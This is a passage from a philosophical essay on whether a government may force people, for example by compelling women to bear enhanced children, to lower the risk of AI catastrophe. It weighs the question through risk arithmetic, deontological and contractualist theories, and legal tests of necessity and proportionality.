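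Persson and Savulescu answered that nobody has ever had unlimited free will, and that some limits people did not choose, such as disgust at eating faeces, are good for them. Rakić replied in 2017 that free will is not a matter of degree, and that compulsory moral enhancement would take it away altogether. This seems too strong. If a drug made people slightly more altruistic, they would still make plans, argue and change their minds, and most of them would surely prefer living that way to extinction.

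But Rakić does not need such a strong claim. A government that treats survival as infinitely valuable has no reason to stop at a slight increase in altruism, and would have to accept any intrusion that added a little safety, including permanent dictatorship. His charge of bias is persuasive against that reasoning, but weaker against someone who gives survival a very large, finite value and also counts the loss of freedom.

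### Would it be enough to enhance some people?

Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsion assumes that leaving a few people unenhanced would be too dangerous. Whether that is true depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that *n* people could do so, that each has a probability *p* of doing it in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them does it is

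yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p* is 0.01% and anyone who receives moral enhancement stops being dangerous. The table shows the yearly risk when different shares of the dangerous people have been enhanced.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | None enhanced | Half enhanced | 90% enhanced | 99% enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 63% | 9.5% |

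If there are 1,000 such people, enhancing half of them cuts the yearly risk almost in half, by 464 basis points. If there are 100,000, enhancing half lowers the risk by only 67 basis points, because the remaining 50,000 almost certainly include someone who acts. A programme would have to enhance 99.9% of the 100,000 to bring the yearly risk down to 1%.

Compulsory programmes miss people too, which weakens the apparent case for compulsion. Crutchfield himself notes that people escape quarantines and refuse vaccines. If a compulsory programme reached 99% of the 100,000, the yearly risk would still be 9.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be 63%. A world with that many dangerous people needs some way to stop them from getting the weapons, however many of them a government enhances.

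Voluntary programmes may reduce risk less than the table shows, because the table assumes that the enhanced half would otherwise be as dangerous as the rest. Suppose that all the danger among the 1,000 comes from 100 people, each with a 0.1% chance of acting in a year. If the other 900 volunteer and those 100 refuse, the risk stays at 9.5%. This is why Persson and Savulescu wanted enhancement to be compulsory.

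Gibson argues that partial coverage could also protect people who refuse. Vaccinating enough people stops a disease from spreading to the unvaccinated, and bad behaviour may spread in a similar way. One study found that rudeness at work passes from person to person, even to people who never met whoever started it. If enough people became kinder, the rest might see fewer bad examples and more good ones.

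If enhancing half the population also halved the danger from everyone else, the yearly risk with 1,000 dangerous people would fall from 9.5% to 2.5%. With 100,000 dangerous people, it would still be 92%. There is also little reason to think the wish to destroy humanity spreads from person to person, as rudeness can in an office. Gibson accepts that herd immunity would not stop a determined individual, and leaves such people to the police and other institutions.

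Moral enhancement has to reach the people who might cause a catastrophe, and the few it misses can undo its benefits. Strong cognitive enhancement is meant to reduce AI risk by producing people who can solve alignment or find another way to avoid catastrophe, and it can do that without reaching everyone. The best argument for compulsory moral enhancement therefore doesn't apply to the enhancement that Benson-Tilsen supports.

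Universal coverage could be harmful. If cognitive enhancement raised the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from 1,000 to 1,100, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to 10.4%, or by 90 basis points. That is more than ten times the total reduction of 8.4 basis points in the earlier example. Both sets of numbers are invented, but Persson and Savulescu's argument gives a reason to worry about a programme that enhances everyone's intelligence without improving their character.

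Compulsion would also add only part of the benefit of enhancement, because some parents would have chosen it anyway. In an earlier example, enhanced people who increased alignment effort by 10% lowered the risk by about 1.2 basis points. If a government doubled their number by force, the risk would fall by about another 1.1 basis points in the same model. This assumes that children whose parents had no choice would be as willing as the others to spend their lives on alignment.

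## Can a small reduction in catastrophe risk outweigh a right?

Suppose a government could lower the risk of AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.95% by forcing 1,000 women to have enhanced children. Counting only people now alive, the policy would save about 4.15 million lives in expectation, or 4,150 for each woman. But it would certainly infringe the rights of all 1,000 women, and it would have only a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

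These numbers are generous to the government. Forcing so few people would almost certainly reduce the risk by much less, and could easily increase it. A generous case is still useful because it shows where theories of rights disagree once the facts are agreed. Someone who simply adds up lives will approve of the policy.

### Absolute rights

An absolutist thinks that nobody may infringe certain rights, whatever the consequences. If the right not to be forced to have a child is one of them, the government may not carry out its policy, even if it would remove the whole 20% risk. The fact that a catastrophe would violate billions of people's rights would not change this, because absolute rights are usually agent-centred constraints. They forbid each of us to commit a certain wrong, but do not give us an equally strong reason to stop others from committing it.

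Absolutism faces a problem when people don't know whether they will infringe a right. Driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and an absolutist who accepted no such risk would forbid almost everything. Absolutists could instead permit acts whose chance of infringing a right is below some limit, say 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that any particular limit looks arbitrary.

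Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a worse problem. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, but you must never shoot one who has no idea what he is doing. Suppose each has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. With a limit of 10%, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

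1 − 0.92² = 15.4%,

so you may not shoot both. You could try judging each shot separately, but then it would be permissible to kill the skiers with two bullets and wrong to kill them with one bullet that passed through both.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. They argued that only individuals hold rights, so the two skiers' chances of being wronged should not be combined. Each skier's chance is only 8%, so on their view you may shoot both.

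This solves the case of the skiers but creates other difficulties. Michael Huemer notes that the same problem returns when someone imposes several small risks on one person. He also objects that the reply favours exposing a crowd to risks just under the limit over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if somebody in the crowd is sure to suffer. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Tenenbaum imagines that driving your car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each individual's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, far below any sensible limit, but surely you may not drive to the shops for running shoes.

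The dispute matters for experiments on children. If researchers tried an unproven method of enhancement on 1,000 children, and each had a 1% chance of serious damage, each child's risk would be well under a 10% limit. But the chance of seriously damaging at least one child would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. The limit would therefore allow the experiment if it applied to each child's risk, but not if it applied to this combined risk.

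Absolutists could instead rank their options by the chance of infringing a right, and look at other consequences only to break ties. They would then have to accept a catastrophe that was certain to happen to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion chance of infringing one person's right. Barrington notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if people ignore sufficiently small chances of doing wrong. But the advice then depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as it does with Buffon's cut-off.

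A neater solution is to cap the value of good consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Saving lives can then never justify an act that is sure to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify an act with up to a 10% risk of doing so.

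Suppose forcing a woman to have a child also counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Turning certain catastrophe into certain survival is worth at most 100 units, so it would justify at most a 10% risk of doing this to one woman. A reduction of five basis points is worth at most 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 units, so it would justify a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the government is planning 1,000 certain infringements. A drawback of the cap is that once a great many lives are at stake, adding billions more makes hardly any difference.

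### How much has to be at stake?

Few people who believe in rights would let everyone die to protect one person's rights. Threshold deontology is the view that ordinary gains in welfare don't justify violating a right, but large enough stakes do. Robert Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended such a threshold. Preventing the certain extinction of humanity would surely pass any threshold, but it is less clear that a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing it would.

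The simplest approach is to multiply the stakes by the probability. Some theories permit killing an innocent person only if doing so saves at least 1,000 others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests modelling such a theory by treating a killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. The threshold for forced reproduction should presumably be lower, but even at 1,000 lives per woman, the policy would need to save only a million lives in expectation. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 basis points would be enough, and the government expects a reduction of five.

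The verdict depends on the estimated reduction in risk and on whose lives count. If the policy lowered the risk by only 0.12 basis points, the figure left after the earlier sceptical adjustment, it would save about 100 lives per woman, far short of the threshold. But if future generations count and a one-basis-point reduction is worth a trillion lives, as Bostrom's figures imply, a reduction of a millionth of a basis point is enough to justify forcing 1,000 women to have children. The women would then have hardly any right to refuse. Threshold deontologists could avoid this by counting only people who already exist, but they would have to explain why future lives have value yet don't count towards the threshold.

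A stricter version of the view also requires a minimum probability that the infringement will prevent the catastrophe. If the minimum is 1%, the policy fails, because its 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe is 20 times too low. The women might want such a rule because in 1,999 cases out of 2,000, the government will have forced them to have children without changing whether humanity survives. Crutchfield's test would not protect them in this way, because it depends only on how likely the catastrophe is.

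Larry Alexander objects that nobody can explain why threshold deontology should set its threshold at one number and not a slightly different one. He also argues that people could exploit the threshold. If a group in danger is one life short of it, someone could endanger one more person, and it would then be permissible to kill an innocent person to save them all.

A similar trick works with probabilities. Suppose a compulsory programme removes a fortieth of whatever risk exists, and the minimum reduction that can justify it is one percentage point. If the baseline risk is 20%, the programme lowers it by half a percentage point and fails the test. If the government carelessly lets the baseline rise to 40%, the same programme lowers it by a full point and passes. The government has gained permission to infringe people's rights by making the world more dangerous. Multiplying stakes by probability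 has the same flaw, since doubling the baseline also doubles the number of lives the programme is expected to save.

### Should we multiply at all?

Tenenbaum argues that people who believe in rights have no good reason to multiply values by probabilities. An investor does so because she wants as much money as possible, but someone who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to maximise anything. It is unclear whether running a 10% risk of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as lying, or disrespectful at all.

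He accepts that probability matters. In one example, a driver could deliver food to a famine-stricken town by crossing fields where children play, but might not see a child in time to stop. If children are often there, he must not cross. During the harvest, when the children have to stay away, he probably must. The example shows that a higher risk to the children can't make crossing more acceptable, but it doesn't show that the right decision comes from multiplying values by probabilities.

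Tenenbaum proposes that moral rules apply to kinds of act. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and different rules govern them. The kind of act doesn't always match the probability of death. He says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by giving him a lift than by firing at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering the man.

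In another example, a man remembers promising his wife that he would do something, but not what it was. He is slightly more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than to do anything else. Buying yogurt would therefore maximise his expected promise-keeping, but he doesn't seem to have a duty to do it. He cannot knowingly keep a promise he has forgotten, so the duty to keep it no longer applies. He may have other duties instead, such as apologising.

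This suggests an objection to the government's policy, even if a government may infringe a right to prevent a catastrophe. On Tenenbaum's account, people can usually do something intentionally only if they know that they can do it. A government that lowers the risk from 20% to 19.95% does not know that it is preventing a catastrophe, and has strong reason to think it isn't. It is taking a precaution, which is a different act and may be subject to a much stricter rule. But the government does know that it is infringing the rights of the 1,000 women.

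The contrast between a known wrong and a doubtful rescue is a good reason not to decide the matter simply by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the probability of saving them. But Tenenbaum's argument works better for Kantians than for threshold deontologists, because anyone who thinks that 1,000 lives can outweigh a right is already counting lives and so has a number to multiply by that probability.

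His approach also leaves it unclear how large a reduction would be enough. He accepts that the boundaries between kinds of act are vague, and is drawn to the view that a very small difference in risk cannot make a wrong act permissible. On that view, a government could not justify the policy just by revising its estimate from 4.9 basis points to 5. But if a large enough reduction would justify the policy, there must be a threshold somewhere, and the theory gives officials little help in finding it.

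### One infringement or the whole programme?

Now suppose the government forces a million women to have enhanced children and lowers the risk from 20% to 19%. This saves 83 million lives in expectation, or 83 for each infringement.

| | Each infringement | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 83 | 83 million |
| Chance of preventing a catastrophe | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
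| Does it save at least 1,000 lives? | No | Yes |
| Does it have at least a 1% chance of working? | No | Yes |

The programme passes both tests, although every act in it fails both.

The test based on lives is easy to repair by scaling the threshold with the number of people whose rights are infringed. A threshold of 1,000 lives protects one person, so a programme that infringes a million people's rights should have to save a billion lives. It saves less than a tenth of that. Without this correction, a government could justify almost any infringement by making it part of a large enough programme. With it, the programme fails for the same reason as the average act, which saves 83 lives rather than the required 1,000.

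The minimum-probability requirement is much harder to fix. If each infringement needs its own 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, then even a programme certain to remove the whole 20% risk could infringe the rights of only 20 people. If only the programme as a whole needs a 1% chance, the rule sets no limit on the number of victims. Neither result seems right, and there is no obvious compromise.

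Averages can also hide pointless infringements. In the original case, the government saved 4,150 lives for each of the 1,000 women it forced to have children. If it forced another 3,150 women for no benefit, the average would still be 1,000 lives per woman. *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, by Curran, describes a similar problem with programmes that protect people from disasters, where a useless project can "piggyback" on the success of the others. Each woman can therefore ask what benefit forcing her in particular would add.

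Sometimes the answer will be uncertain because enhanced people can succeed only as a large group. If nobody knows how large the group has to be, each additional person has some chance of bringing it to the required size. The expected benefit of forcing her mother is that chance multiplied by what the group would achieve.

Tenenbaum thinks that a series of acts can have a different moral status from the acts that make it up. He imagines bringing his dog to work when an unknown colleague has a severe allergy. The dog would harm her only if the three of them got stuck in a lift together, so he may bring it occasionally. If he becomes the lift operator, bringing the dog every day would create a serious risk, so he shouldn't do that, though he could still bring it very occasionally.

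Here acts that are permissible one at a time add up to something wrong, but the government needs acts that are wrong one at a time to add up to something permissible. Criminal courts don't show that this is possible. A state may set them up even though they will eventually convict some innocent people, but Tenenbaum adds that we would not accept a system that punished Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, even if this somehow reduced the number of wrongful convictions. The women in the compulsory programme are all in Jane's position, because the government knows that it will infringe the rights of each of them, while a court that makes an honest mistake doesn't know whom it is wronging.

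### What could each person object to?

Contractualists don't add up lives. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, and they may not combine their objections. For example, a hundred people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death.

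Reducing the risk by five basis points raises each person's chance of surviving by 1 in 2,000. For someone with 40 years left to live, that adds about a week of life on average, or less if the catastrophe is decades away. A woman whom the government forces through IVF and pregnancy has a much stronger complaint than someone who loses a week of life, and it makes no difference that 8.3 billion people would each gain the week.

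*If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charity. It suggests that contractualist donors should consider how strong the individual claims they can satisfy per dollar are, and that a claim's strength depends largely on how much the person stands to gain.

This comparison is *ex ante*, meaning that it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Johann Frick's 2015 paper *Contractualism and Social Risk* defends such an approach. The approach explains why it is permissible to drive through residential streets, although some drivers will kill someone. Everyone accepts a small risk in return for the convenience of driving, and everyone's prospects improve.

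But the *ex ante* view seems to allow the policy if the government chooses its victims by lottery. Suppose the government draws 1,000 names from 50 million women. Before the draw, each woman has a 1-in-50,000 chance of being chosen, and the policy raises her chance of survival by 1 in 2,000. She is 25 times as likely to have her life saved as to be forced to have a child, so she might well prefer the policy.

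Frick blocks this by requiring that a policy be justifiable at every stage. After the draw, the government has to force particular women, and it can no longer tell them that they face only a small risk. Driving is different because a driver never has to harm someone he can identify. Sven Ove Hansson's principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, might also rule out the lottery. It allows exposing someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, and a lottery that always placed the burden on women would hardly be equitable.

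Other contractualists compare outcomes instead of prospects, which is known as the *ex post* view. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains why this view doesn't help the government. If air pollution gave each of 8.3 billion people a separate 1-in-2,000 chance of death, about 4 million of them would die, and each of those would have a much stronger complaint than someone who merely faced the risk. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which the policy saves 4 million people. Instead, each of the 8.3 billion people has a possible complaint about dying, which Curran would discount by 99.95%, the chance that the policy makes no difference.

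Curran's own example is about whom to help. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death to 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that anyone sceptical about adding up different people's complaints should choose to treat the patients, whether that sceptic compares people's prospects or their outcomes.

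She sees that this has an awkward consequence. In her chapter on the complaints of future people, a volcano has a 0.05% chance (five basis points) of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the government can either remove that risk or treat a dying man called Donald. Removing the risk would save 5,000 lives in expectation. Most people think the government should remove the risk, but the theory favours treating Donald.

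Curran's main answer is that governments should justify programmes of protection as a whole. A single project with a 0.05% chance of saving a city will probably save nobody, but 4,600 independent projects of this kind would have a 90% chance of saving at least one city, so the government could expect to satisfy some very strong complaints. This answer isn't entirely satisfactory, because she admits that a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives also seems worth having.

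She doubts that the answer works for the catastrophes that worry longtermists, since a programme would need an impractical number of projects. For AI, the chance that the projects make a difference also cannot exceed the baseline risk, however many there are. If that risk is 20%, 400 policies that each removed five basis points would eliminate it, but there would still be an 80% chance that they had made no difference. Floods and volcanic eruptions recur, so precautions against them eventually make a difference, but an AI catastrophe cannot keep happening.

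### Can small complaints add up?

Some philosophers allow people's complaints to add up in certain cases. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) argues that we should save a large enough number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person's life, but that no number of very minor harms can outweigh a death. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 64% took a similar view, saying that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could.

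In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) separates harms that can together outweigh a death from those that cannot by asking how far a person may favour herself. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her only dose of medicine on herself, even if it could save a stranger's life, but she may not do this to avoid a headache. Her claim to avoid paraplegia therefore counts against the stranger's claim, and enough claims like it can outweigh a life. Her claim to avoid a headache does not count.

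Curran extends this test to risk. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. He must cross to help, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him. Tiny risks of death are therefore like headaches, and no number of them can outweigh one person's near-certain death.

The five-basis-point policy is a harder case than Curran's. It improves each person's chance of survival by 1 in 2,000, a thousand times as much as the 1 in 2 million from research in her example. The women are also not about to die. Many people would say that Harry may refuse to accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of death to save a stranger from being forced to have a child. If they are right, his complaint counts, and 8.3 billion complaints like it would easily outweigh those of 1,000 women.

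But Voorhoeve limits his principle to public efforts to relieve naturally occurring harms, where the outcomes are certain. The women are asking the government not to use force against them, rather than asking for a share of its help. For a right of this kind, the test should be whether Harry may force a stranger to have a child in order to remove a 1-in-2,000 risk to himself, and he plainly may not. Adding more people like Harry doesn't strengthen the government's case if none of them may do this for himself.

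The same distinction makes the volcano less of a problem for defenders of rights. Curran suspects that no theory can consistently reject adding up trivial harms and also let us protect people against catastrophes. Someone who concludes that small risks should add up may spend public money on the volcano instead of on Donald, but it doesn't follow that the government may take one of Donald's kidneys to pay for the work.

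### Breaking moral rules for a 1-in-100,000 gain

In 2022, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about dying with dignity argued for breaking moral rules whenever this would improve humanity's odds of survival by, say, 1 in 100,000. The commenter wrote that dignity would be worthless if everyone was dead, and that nothing mattered more than preserving humanity. If the figure means an absolute change in probability, it is a tenth of a basis point, or 83,000 lives saved in expectation.

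Another participant replied that most people are bad at judging such small changes and may even get the sign wrong. Yudkowsky asked what the plans were and whether they would work. The reader suggested widespread propaganda, an indefinite halt to the supply of computer chips, and sanctions against AI researchers, all to allow more time for work on alignment. Yudkowsky asked whether almost everybody would still die if such a plan succeeded. He advised the reader not to damage the reputation of people who were preparing for a better opportunity, and said it was a mistake to assume that giving up one's ethics must bring some benefit.

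The reader then asked about human enhancement. Yudkowsky doubted there would be enough time but favoured starting anyway. The reader also returned to an earlier suggestion to put an electrode in a researcher's brain and let a colleague control the rewards.

Yudkowsky's reply is sensible advice about estimates. Suppose one of ten rule-breaking plans would lower the risk by five basis points, and each of the other nine would raise it by one because of scandals, lost allies or political retaliation. Carrying out all ten would raise the risk by four basis points. If the plans' supporters can't tell the good one from the others, they should refuse all of them, even though each plan looks beneficial to the person proposing it.

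A rule based on this reasoning can be firm. People may do better by never breaking certain moral rules than by calculating each time, just as a recovering gambler may do better by never entering a casino. But the rule is still justified by the fact that breaking it tends to make things worse. Another commenter suspected that talk of unintended consequences sometimes lets people follow ordinary moral rules while claiming to care only about results. That may be unfair to Yudkowsky, but it points to a gap in his reply, because objecting that a plan won't work is different from saying that its victims have a right to refuse.

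So his answer corrects the estimate without defending rights. If good evidence showed that forcing 1,000 women to have enhanced children would lower the risk by five basis points, even after counting the scandal and the lost allies, he would no longer object, but the women still could.

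## Must a policy that infringes rights be necessary and likely to work?

If the government wants to force a woman to have an enhanced child, she can object that reducing the risk of catastrophe by five basis points is too small a benefit to justify it. She can also ask whether the government could achieve the same reduction in some other way, and whether its plan has a reasonable chance of working. Both requirements are common in the ethics and law of justified harm. The first, necessity, requires that no less infringing means would achieve the same end. The second, the success condition, requires that the infringement have a good enough chance of achieving that end.

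### Basis points have substitutes

A government that wants to use human enhancement to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by five basis points has to explain why it can't get the same reduction another way. A one-basis-point reduction from a treaty makes humanity as much safer as one from an enhanced mathematician. Necessity is easy to claim under the all-or-nothing framing, in which humanity will die unless enhanced people save it.

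The government cannot show that its policy is necessary merely by saying that it aims to create enhanced people, which no treaty can do. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) shows why. Two runaway trolleys are each heading towards five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, and diverting the second would kill nobody. Killing the workman is the only way to save the first five, yet it is plainly wrong, because the bystander could save the other five instead. A harm is therefore unnecessary if a less harmful act would do as much good, even if that act would not reach the same goal.

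The alternatives will rarely be equally effective. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) considers a man who can shoot his attacker dead, with a 90% chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 50% chance. If necessity required the least harmful option that might work, he would have to disarm her even if that had only a 10% chance of saving him. He could kill her even if disarming her had an 85% chance, however, if the only alternatives that counted were those at least as likely to work as killing her. Lazar rejects both rules and instead compares the options in pairs, asking whether the more harmful one reduces the risk enough to justify the extra harm. Jeff McMahan takes a similar view in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, where the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off between the chance of success and the expected harm.

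Suppose forcing 1,000 women to have enhanced children would lower the risk by five basis points, and a policy that infringes no one's rights would lower it by four with the same resources. Then only the additional reduction of one basis point could justify the infringement.

| Forced enhancement compared with | Extra reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Lives saved per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
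| Doing nothing | 5 basis points | 4,150,000 | 4,150 |
| The policy that respects rights | 1 basis point | 830,000 | 830 |

If it takes 1,000 lives to outweigh one woman's right, as in the earlier example of a moral threshold, forced enhancement meets the threshold compared with doing nothing but not compared with the other policy. Lazar uses "proportionality" for the comparison between an option and doing no harm, and points out that several options can be proportionate when only one is necessary.

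The remaining basis point is also harder to establish than the original five. If each policy's estimate has an independent error of three basis points, the difference between the estimates has an error of about 4.2. Taken at face value, the estimates give only a 59% chance that forced enhancement reduces the risk more than its rival. Some errors, such as a mistaken baseline, would affect both estimates and partly cancel out, so the comparison may be somewhat more reliable.

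### What else could lower the risk?

Published estimates of what other policies would achieve are scarce and rough. In the microdooms model, ten extra careers in AI safety reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by about one basis point, but this figure depends on an assumed effect for the whole field and ignores diminishing returns.

The log-uniform model allows for diminishing returns and lets us compare several policies on the same assumptions. As before, we assume that alignment's difficulty could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, that the field has 10,000 researchers, and that failing to solve alignment leads to catastrophe 40% of the time. For the two waiting periods before companies use new models in AI research, we use Gould and Bostock's estimated delays of 37 and 126 days, and assume that AGI is ten years away and that researchers spread their work evenly over those years.

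| Policy | Reduction in risk | Who bears the main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary enhancement that adds 10% to alignment effort | 1.2 basis points | Families who choose it |
| Doubling the number of enhanced people by force | A further 1.1 | Women who refused |
| Hiring 26 more ordinary researchers | 1.1 | Whoever pays them |
| A 14-day wait | 4.4 | AI companies |
| A 60-day wait | 15 | AI companies |

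Hiring 26 ordinary researchers would therefore reduce the risk as much as the forced part of the enhancement programme. So few are enough because they can start now, whereas in the model there is only a 3% chance that enough enhanced people will be working on safety in time.

Someone who thinks no unenhanced person can solve alignment will reject the last three rows, since more work by people who cannot succeed achieves nothing. The main alternative to forced enhancement would then be voluntary enhancement, and the government would have to show that a safe, free service would attract too few families. Slowing AI would still help, because it would give enhanced people more time to grow up.

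An alternative counts only if the person who has to choose could use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender who doesn't know karate need not try to stop an attacker with a perfect karate chop. A trapdoor that he has no reason to suspect doesn't make his use of force unnecessary either. If Amodei is right that a pause is infeasible, a long pause doesn't count as an alternative. But he has proposed waits of 60 to 90 days, and a government powerful enough to make women undergo IVF could presumably make a few companies wait two months.

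Governments can also be responsible for having few options left. In another case from the encyclopedia, a victim destroys his own Taser and then has to shoot his attacker to survive. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks such earlier choices don't matter if the attacker is culpable, but do make it harder to justify harming someone who is not. The women in the compulsory programme threaten nobody. If a government declined for years to regulate AI and then announced that only forced enhancement could still help, the women could fairly complain that it had given up a less harmful option.

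### Why not do everything?

An advocate of coercion can reply that humanity needs all the safety it can get, and that a coercive policy can reduce risk further even when there is a good alternative. If the alternative removes four basis points of risk and the coercive policy removes five, doing both removes about nine.

This is correct when the policies don't compete for the same money, people or political support. The earlier comparison assumed that they did, so the government had to choose between them. If it can afford both, it should carry out the policy that respects rights and then compare forced enhancement with the next best use of the remaining resources. If that is a third policy, which infringes nobody's rights and removes 3.5 basis points, forced enhancement has only the extra 1.5 basis points to justify it. A baseline risk of 20% is 2,000 basis points, so a government is unlikely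 to run out of harmless ways to reduce it after one or two attempts.

Every worthwhile alternative could eventually be in use. All five basis points would then count in favour of forced enhancement, and the women could no longer object that it is unnecessary. Their case would depend on whether five basis points are enough to outweigh a right.

Policies can also interfere with each other. If news of forced pregnancies made families avoid fertility clinics, a voluntary programme that would have removed four basis points of risk might remove only one. If the forced programme removed five, the two together would remove six instead of nine, only two more than the voluntary programme would have removed alone.

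### A reasonable chance of success

The philosopher Daniel Statman invented a case in which Wayne, surrounded by men who have come to kill him, has a few bullets left. He can shoot one or two of them but has practically no chance of surviving. If harm is justified only when it can avert the threat, Wayne has to let them kill him without a fight, which Statman thinks is absurd. He suggests that Wayne is justified in fighting because resisting defends his honour, even if it can't save his life.

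Uniacke (2014) argues in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* that a just war needs a reasonable prospect of success, while personal self-defence can be justified even when the prospect is poor. She attributes this difference to the nature of political authority and responsibility. Wayne is fighting for his own life, but a government that starts a hopeless war sacrifices the people it is responsible for. Uniacke also treats the rule that war must be a last resort as a necessity condition, much like the one in self-defence.

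A compulsory enhancement programme is closer to war in this respect, because the state decides and other people bear the burden. It is also harder to justify than ordinary self-defence, because the women it harms keep all their rights, whereas Wayne's attackers have lost their right not to be shot. The state would have to argue that infringing the women's rights is the lesser evil, which requires the good to be much greater than the harm and normally leaves the victims with a claim to compensation. The state also could not appeal to honour, since there is nothing honourable in coercing people who have done no wrong.

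If success means preventing a catastrophe, a programme that lowers the risk by five basis points has a 1-in-2,000 chance of success, which few people would call reasonable. But the government could define success as lowering the risk and claim that its programme is certain to succeed. There is some support for counting partial protection as success. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes Uniacke's requirement that a defender must believe his force can fend off the threat "to some extent".

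Even on this generous definition, success isn't certain. Under the sceptical prior used earlier, an estimate of 50 basis points left only a 51% chance that enhancement would lower the risk at all. A state that applied the success condition this way would be forcing women to have children for a programme almost as likely to make humanity less safe as safer.

Lazar's approach doesn't need a separate minimum chance of success, because the probability already affects how much risk an option removes. He thinks "reasonable prospects of success" could be a rule of thumb, but that any particular minimum would be arbitrary. This is simpler, but it protects the women less, because enough lives at stake could make up for any chance of success, however small.

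### How courts weigh a right against a benefit

Many constitutional and human rights courts use a four-step proportionality test. Columbia Law School's *Justice Barak, Former President of Israeli Supreme Court, Addresses Human Rights* sets out the version Aharon Barak defends. A law that limits a right must have a proper purpose, and its means must be capable of achieving that purpose. No less restrictive means can be equally effective. Finally, the judge weighs the law's marginal benefit to the public against its marginal damage to the right.

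An alternative rules out forced enhancement at the third step only if it is equally effective. Forced enhancement worth five basis points could therefore pass even though an alternative worth four exists. At the fourth step, the government could then count only the extra basis point in the policy's favour. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, calls this final step the most important of the tests.

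One of his examples is the barrier that Israel built in the West Bank. According to B'Tselem's *Judgment of the High Court of Justice in Beit Sourik*, villagers north-west of Jerusalem challenged the route in 2004, and an Israeli organisation that joined them proposed another route that would harm the villagers much less. The court accepted that the army could not fully achieve its purpose by less harmful means. It still rejected 30 of the 40 kilometres in dispute, because the harm of cutting villagers off from their farmland was out of proportion to the security gained from that exact route.

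Balancing leaves judges plenty of room to disagree. In another case that Barak describes, Israel had replaced individual checks with a ban on entry by Israeli citizens' spouses who lived in the occupied territories. Five of the eleven judges thought the additional security did not justify the additional harm, five thought it did, and one held that the law had already failed the necessity test. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Canadian courts rely mainly on the necessity test, while German and Israeli courts emphasise the final balance. A policy that is slightly more effective but much more intrusive than the alternative might therefore be more likely to be upheld in Canada.

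The German legal theorist Robert Alexy expresses the final balance as a formula:

weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂).

The top line describes the right and the bottom line the public benefit. *I*₁ is how seriously the policy interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how important the benefit is. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. The *W*s are the general importance of the two principles at stake, and they cancel out if the principles are equally important. The *R*s measure how reliable the evidence is, with 1 for a certain claim, ½ for a plausible one and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is greater than 1.

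Forced pregnancy is a serious interference, and the government knows that it will happen, so the numerator is 4 × 1. Suppose the reduction in AI risk also counts as serious, but the evidence for it is only "not evidently false". The denominator is then 4 × ¼, and the result is 4, so the women's rights outweigh the reduction in risk.

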